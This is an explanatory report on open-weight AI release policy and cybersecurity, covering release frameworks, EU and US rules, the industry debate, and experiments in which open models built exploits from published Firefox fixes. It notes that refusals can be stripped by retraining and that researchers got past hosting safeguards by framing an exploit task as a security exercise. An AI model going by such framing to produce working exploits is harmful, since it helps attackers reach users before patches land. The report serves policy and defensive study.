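Because OpenAI can't intervene after an open-weight release, it gives more weight than before to what the model adds to existing technology. This counts heavily against a model that would be the first of its kind and favours one that follows similar models.

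Tse and colleagues go furthest, asking developers to consider together where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after a well-resourced actor has retrained it, and how much harm society can absorb. Publishing the weights increases the risk from the first two factors, because ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations all get the model at once, and a professional team can remove the safeguards for everyone else. The framework therefore considers an open model dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

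It doesn't say how much lower, but the answer depends on the share *s* of a model's potential harm that a host's filters, monitoring and fixes would prevent. An open-weight model does as much harm as a hosted one when its potential harm is 1 − *s* times as large. The limit for open models should therefore be half the limit for hosted ones if the controls prevent half the harm, and 90% of it if they prevent a tenth. This leaves out the harm that continues after a host would have withdrawn the model, which made up most of the difference in the earlier two-period example. Nobody has measured *s* for a real provider, so any specific lower limit is a guess.

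The framework sorts models into three zones. Green models can go straight to full publication. Yellow models need restrictions, such as a staged release or access only for vetted researchers, and red models should stay unpublished. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the only responses the framework offers are actions by others, such as sharing sites and defenders. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can help make it obsolete.

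Z.ai helped to write the framework and has an interest in showing that careful companies can publish strong models. The document presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice, but does not report the model's zone or how it scored against the red lines, so readers can't tell whether the stricter limits would have changed the decision.

### European and American rules

These assessments are mostly voluntary. At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*), but a company can ignore its own framework. *Beyond the Binary* points out that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its framework, and that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

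The European Union has gone further than the United States in setting duties for developers. Its AI Act partly exempts open models, but not the most capable ones. Tse and colleagues explain that developers of open models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale dangers from the most advanced general-purpose models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in final form in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements.

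The Code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open models after release, so it encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model. These measures can't replace the information that monitoring would have provided, and developers can report only the incidents they hear about.

Responsibility can also pass to someone who changes the model. Under the EU rules, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This could apply to a firm that retrains GLM-5.3 for hacking and sells the result in Europe, but it is unlikely to influence an anonymous user who uploads a copy with its refusals removed.

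The United States had no enforceable federal framework for the release of open weights when *Beyond the Binary* appeared in July 2025. Government testing has since depended on institutes that publish findings. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights came out, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, so the company could still have changed its plans.

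Bills before Congress in December 2026 propose more government testing of advanced models. The Code leaves most testing to the developer, so government tests would be more independent. For open weights, they would matter only if they took place before publication and covered versions fine-tuned for harmful tasks. Testing only the released version, with its refusals intact, would miss what the model could do after such training, a weakness OpenAI set out to avoid in 2025.

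Neither jurisdiction can easily stop a developer abroad from publishing, and the strongest open models for cyber work now come from China. *Beyond the Binary* describes China's 2023 rules on generative AI as mainly about content, intellectual property and users' rights. Tse and colleagues report that a Chinese standards committee has since called for model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. These are recommendations, and like a licence, they depend on the downloader's cooperation.

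## Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Publishing model weights could reduce harm overall if it helped defenders more than attackers. A large group of technology companies made roughly that claim in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, had more than 270 signatories by August 3. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need "comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks because attackers already use advanced AI. They add that open models let many teams find and repair flaws, as open-source software did.

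Defenders' need for comparable tools is a good reason to give them strong models, but verified-access schemes can do that without giving the models to everyone. The argument for open weights therefore depends on the defenders whom those schemes serve badly, such as Hugging Face's investigators in July.

The argument about many teams is stronger for ordinary software than for models, since developers can't repair copies of a model that are already published. A fix to ordinary software can reach every user, but only if someone writes it and users install it.

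Replying for Anthropic on July 27, Dario Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite "at least as likely".

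Amodei's example came from biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccinating a population takes years even when everything goes well. Software can be fixed faster, because a repair is easy to copy and a browser update can reach millions of people within days. The comparison fits better where updates are installed slowly. Amodei wanted testing before release to settle the question, but testing a model can show only whether it can build an exploit, not how long a hospital will take to install the update that stops it.

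In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, and that the same abilities can also benefit defenders. They did not estimate which effect is larger.

### What each side stands to gain

Many signatories would earn more if open models spread. NVIDIA and AMD sell the chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and Hugging Face distributes the models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and demand for these rises when attacks increase. Google's and OpenAI's incentives are less clear, because they compete with Anthropic in closed models but also publish some open ones. They abstained at first, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, and signed while Anthropic was facing criticism for staying out.

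Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting open-weight models. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reported that the bank Revolut said it cut coding costs by 90% by moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. In The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong*, Andrew Ng accused closed-model companies of stepping up their lobbying against open rivals, and cited Hugging Face's investigation as proof that open models make defence easier.

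A motive doesn't make either side wrong. In *a year to fix security*, a software developer writing as jyn noted that Anthropic has a financial reason to discourage open models but agreed with its warning. Experiments that outsiders can repeat are more useful here than either side's statements.

### Epoch AI's test of the patch gap

The patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it, is a good test of whether defenders or attackers gain more, because both sides start with the same information. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements. An attacker who recognises a security fix learns where the current version is vulnerable. The defenders have already found the flaw and written the fix, so a better model helps them less at this stage than it helps the attacker.

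The danger appeared first in closed models. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and another 8 from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

The research organisation Epoch AI then tested GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a setup meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, using only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Visiting the attacker's web page would have been enough for a file to be stolen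 from a person's computer, and the same attack could have taken saved passwords.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Attempts could run for up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12. The total spent on Firefox exceeded $100,000 because it included preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. That is more than $16,000 for each of the six versions, so the $1,000 figure applies to someone who has already done the preparation. A criminal group could also spread the cost of preparation over many attacks.

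Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 in spending. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

On the latest Firefox versions, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw. It rediscovered that flaw by itself in every attempt, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. The team expects the fix to make such attacks harder but hasn't shown that it would stop them.

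The second flaw supports the industry letter, because researchers outside Mozilla used an open model to find a serious weakness, which Mozilla then fixed. It also shows the risk, since anyone else running GLM-5.3 on the same task before October 27 could well have found the flaw and kept it secret.

Ament and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 through several companies' hosting services, including Z.ai's own, and triggered no safeguard or refusal on any of them. They had framed the task as a security exercise, and an attacker could have done the same.

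The faster an attacker can turn a fix into an attack, the longer users are exposed. If the patch gap lasts *G* days and the attacker needs *t* days, users are vulnerable for *G* − *t* days, or not at all if *t* is larger than *G*.

| Software | Patch gap | Vulnerable days if an attack takes 30 days to build | Vulnerable days if it takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser: fix public 7 days before release, installed 3 days after | 10 days | 0 | 8 |
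| Same browser, fix private until release | 3 days | 0 | 1 |
| Home router: update installed after 60 days | 60 days | 30 | 58 |

Quick updates fully protect the browser's users while attacks take a month to build. Once attacks take two days, the browser's maker has to hide its fixes or ship them almost at once. Router owners were vulnerable even before attacks got faster, and are now at risk for about twice as many days. KIberblick reports that Epoch's team worries most about router firmware and phone operating systems, whose updates often take weeks or months.

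Epoch recommends keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the main release faster, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Software makers should assume that attackers will use any published fix against the current version. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which may still be too slow. Keeping fixes private stops outside volunteers on open-source projects from checking them, so the advice limits some of the openness that the letter's signatories credit with making software secure.

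Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and their experiment couldn't support one. It covers only one stage, which begins after the defenders have found the flaw.

### Whether repairs keep up with discoveries

AI has greatly increased the number of known flaws. Epoch AI counts serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large software organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April was about 490. These organisations published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch cautions that part of the increase may come from more people looking, and that the count excludes flaws that have been found but not yet disclosed. The count also does not measure how many users have installed the fixes.

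Repairs have increased much more slowly where volunteers have to write them. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, followed the results of Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects for Project Glasswing.

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model reported | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,587 |
| Disclosed to the projects' maintainers | about 530 |
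| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Some had probably received their reports only recently, so the share would have risen later. But several had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes that fast. Aspen Digital concludes that defenders are now limited by checking reports and by writing and installing fixes, rather than by finding flaws.

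Installing the patch, the last step, is the slowest for most organisations. Axios reports that most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet patched. Patching takes time because companies need to test updates and often have to take systems offline to install them. The median time to fully fix a flaw on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited has risen from 32 to 43 days, according to Aspen Digital. Meanwhile, the average time from disclosure to first known attack has fallen below one day, though this average covers only flaws that were attacked.

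These figures weaken the argument that giving defenders more capable models will protect them. A tool that mainly finds flaws helps attackers immediately but gives overloaded maintainers a longer queue. Defenders need help confirming reports and writing and testing fixes, which models can also provide. Aspen Digital wants the US government to distribute models to defenders along with training and support for checking results, and warns that models alone would produce "noise without signal".

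It may no longer be possible to restrict models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that they accept governments can't keep offensive AI from malicious users. If governments can't, attackers will have strong models whatever defenders are allowed to use, and the useful question is how quickly everyone else can repair their systems.

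### Lambert's prediction and revision

Nathan Lambert, who predicted how much damage a strong open model would do, writes the newsletter Interconnects, and his company signed the letter. After the Mythos announcement in April, he argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the delay before open developers match a closed model is "a total blessing" because it allows time to monitor new abilities while still leaving a useful open ecosystem. In August, he said in Interconnects that the summer's events had made him more convinced of the need for open models near the frontier.

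Early in October he went further, writing that if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached about the same level, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. He argued that the predictions of disaster could be tested against events and were proving wrong.

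However, a quiet September is weak evidence about what a leak in April would have done. Project Glasswing's partners spent the months in between finding and repairing flaws, which an April leak would have exposed before the repairs. Lambert's own praise for the delay implies that this time mattered. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by six to seven months on Epoch's index of cyber tests, and defenders used that time. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to notice.

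After a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October", Lambert (2026) partly revised his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30. He largely stood by his prediction but wrote that he was "nervous about it", and he stressed that he is not a cyber expert. He now expects the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He conceded that, for readers who had not expected such turbulence, the word "fine" undersells what is coming.

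He still thinks some warnings were exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's remark that Mythos in the wrong hands would be "an actual disaster". Epoch's Firefox result didn't change his mind, because an attacker with a working exploit still has to get victims to visit the page and then profit from the stolen files.

The revision makes the prediction harder to test, since "fine" now covers a lot of serious trouble. Lambert offers a better dividing line, between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down. By the end of October, technology companies were having to work extra hard. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that incident responders were strained, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working.

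### What the autumn's incidents can show

PHP2Shell, disclosed in October, is a pair of flaws in PHP, which runs on roughly 69% of websites whose server language is known. According to *php2shell*, an article by the security company Hacktron, a researcher found the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's Daybreak programme and worked with PHP's maintainers on a fix. Several other prominent exploits from the period also came from researchers with access to the strongest closed models, and Hacktron knew of nothing comparable from open models. Verified access worked as intended for these discoveries, although publishing the PHP fix let attackers learn of the flaws before millions of websites had installed it.

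Hacktron found no convincing public evidence of large-scale attacks using PHP2Shell by October 26, though someone had broken into a researcher's decoy servers. Hacktron suggests that this is because stolen data is hard to turn into money and crime carries the risk of prison. It also suggests that attackers may be relying on open models that can't adapt a known attack to each new target, which is the hard part.

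Hacktron tested the second explanation by giving five models a working exploit and asking them to make it work against a different, isolated server.

| Model | Weights | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded | 3.5 hours | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded | 6.2 hours | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Failed | Over 20 hours | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Failed | Over 20 hours | $4 |
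| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Failed | Over 18 hours | $120 |

This supports Hacktron's explanation, but it comes from one target and apparently one run per model. GLM-5.3 came close, with an attack that worked locally but not against the remote server. Its failure here is compatible with its success on Firefox, because Epoch's team let it test its attack on a copy of the browser. If open models stay several months behind closed ones, the protection may also be gone by spring 2027.

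For most attacks, outsiders don't know which model the attackers used, if any. Lambert mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, but notes that the industry has a long history of thefts. Blaming open weights for such a case or assuming they played no part would be a guess, since developers have no record of how their models are used when run privately.

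Timing doesn't show whether open weights cause more attacks either. Stronger closed models and many published fixes arrived in the same months as GLM-5.3, so any of these could have contributed to an increase in attacks after its release. Some AI-assisted attacks came earlier. In May, Google identified an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and stopped the attack, Aspen Digital recounts. Google believes AI helped develop the exploit. GLM-5.2 did not exist yet, so the attacker didn't need the summer's strongest open models.

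The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* at the end of October that there had been no major damage because security testers and well-meaning researchers had carried out most of the important hacks so far. He called this "borrowed time". His observation covers the hacks that became public, and thieves, unlike researchers, usually don't publish theirs.

### Who gains what

Large software makers have gained the most so far. Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 that it had found with Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that this helps defenders. Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding one flaw, while the maker had to find them all. That advantage shrinks when a machine can find the same flaws cheaply, which gives defenders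 a chance to win "decisively".

Epoch's attacks on Firefox came six months later, so winning will take defenders longer than fixing one large batch of flaws. Mozilla also found those 271 flaws with a closed model that Anthropic had given it early. Its experience is strong evidence for giving defenders capable models, but not for publishing weights, because a company of Mozilla's standing can usually get a closed model.

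Small organisations mostly install software that others write, so they have to wait for the supplier's repair, and they are slow to apply it. Mid-sized firms take longest to remove known weaknesses, 56 days on average, according to research reported by TechInformed. Aspen Digital notes that many defenders have no experience of vulnerability research and can't judge what a model's output means. An open model can help a small firm that has someone able to use it. Without such a person, the firm faces faster attackers and gains little unless a security company or government runs the model for it.

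Skilled attackers need a model's expertise less than amateurs do. mtslive's *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that a state with hundreds of hackers would gain only a small advantage from Mythos over GLM-5.2, while an amateur would gain a lot. Skilled groups gain other things from open weights, such as privacy and the freedom to retrain the model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta and has since co-founded a security start-up, says these gains include the ability to find unknown flaws "in the shadows" and build reliable exploits for them. In the ChinaTalk interview *cyber apocalypse now*, he predicted that states would train open models such as GLM and Kimi further into powerful weapons, though he thinks AI has favoured defenders so far.

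Novices could gain the most in principle, because a model supplies the skill they lack. Epoch's result is the strongest evidence, since GLM-5.3 chose the flaws and built the attack with almost no guidance. But experienced researchers had built the environment it worked in, and they had already spent a great deal of money. Hacktron also says it had to guide open models constantly on hard targets and almost never got a reliable exploit. A novice in late 2026 can probably use an open model to exploit common flaws in ordinary websites, but would struggle with a well-maintained target until someone shares the preparatory work in a ready-to-use form.
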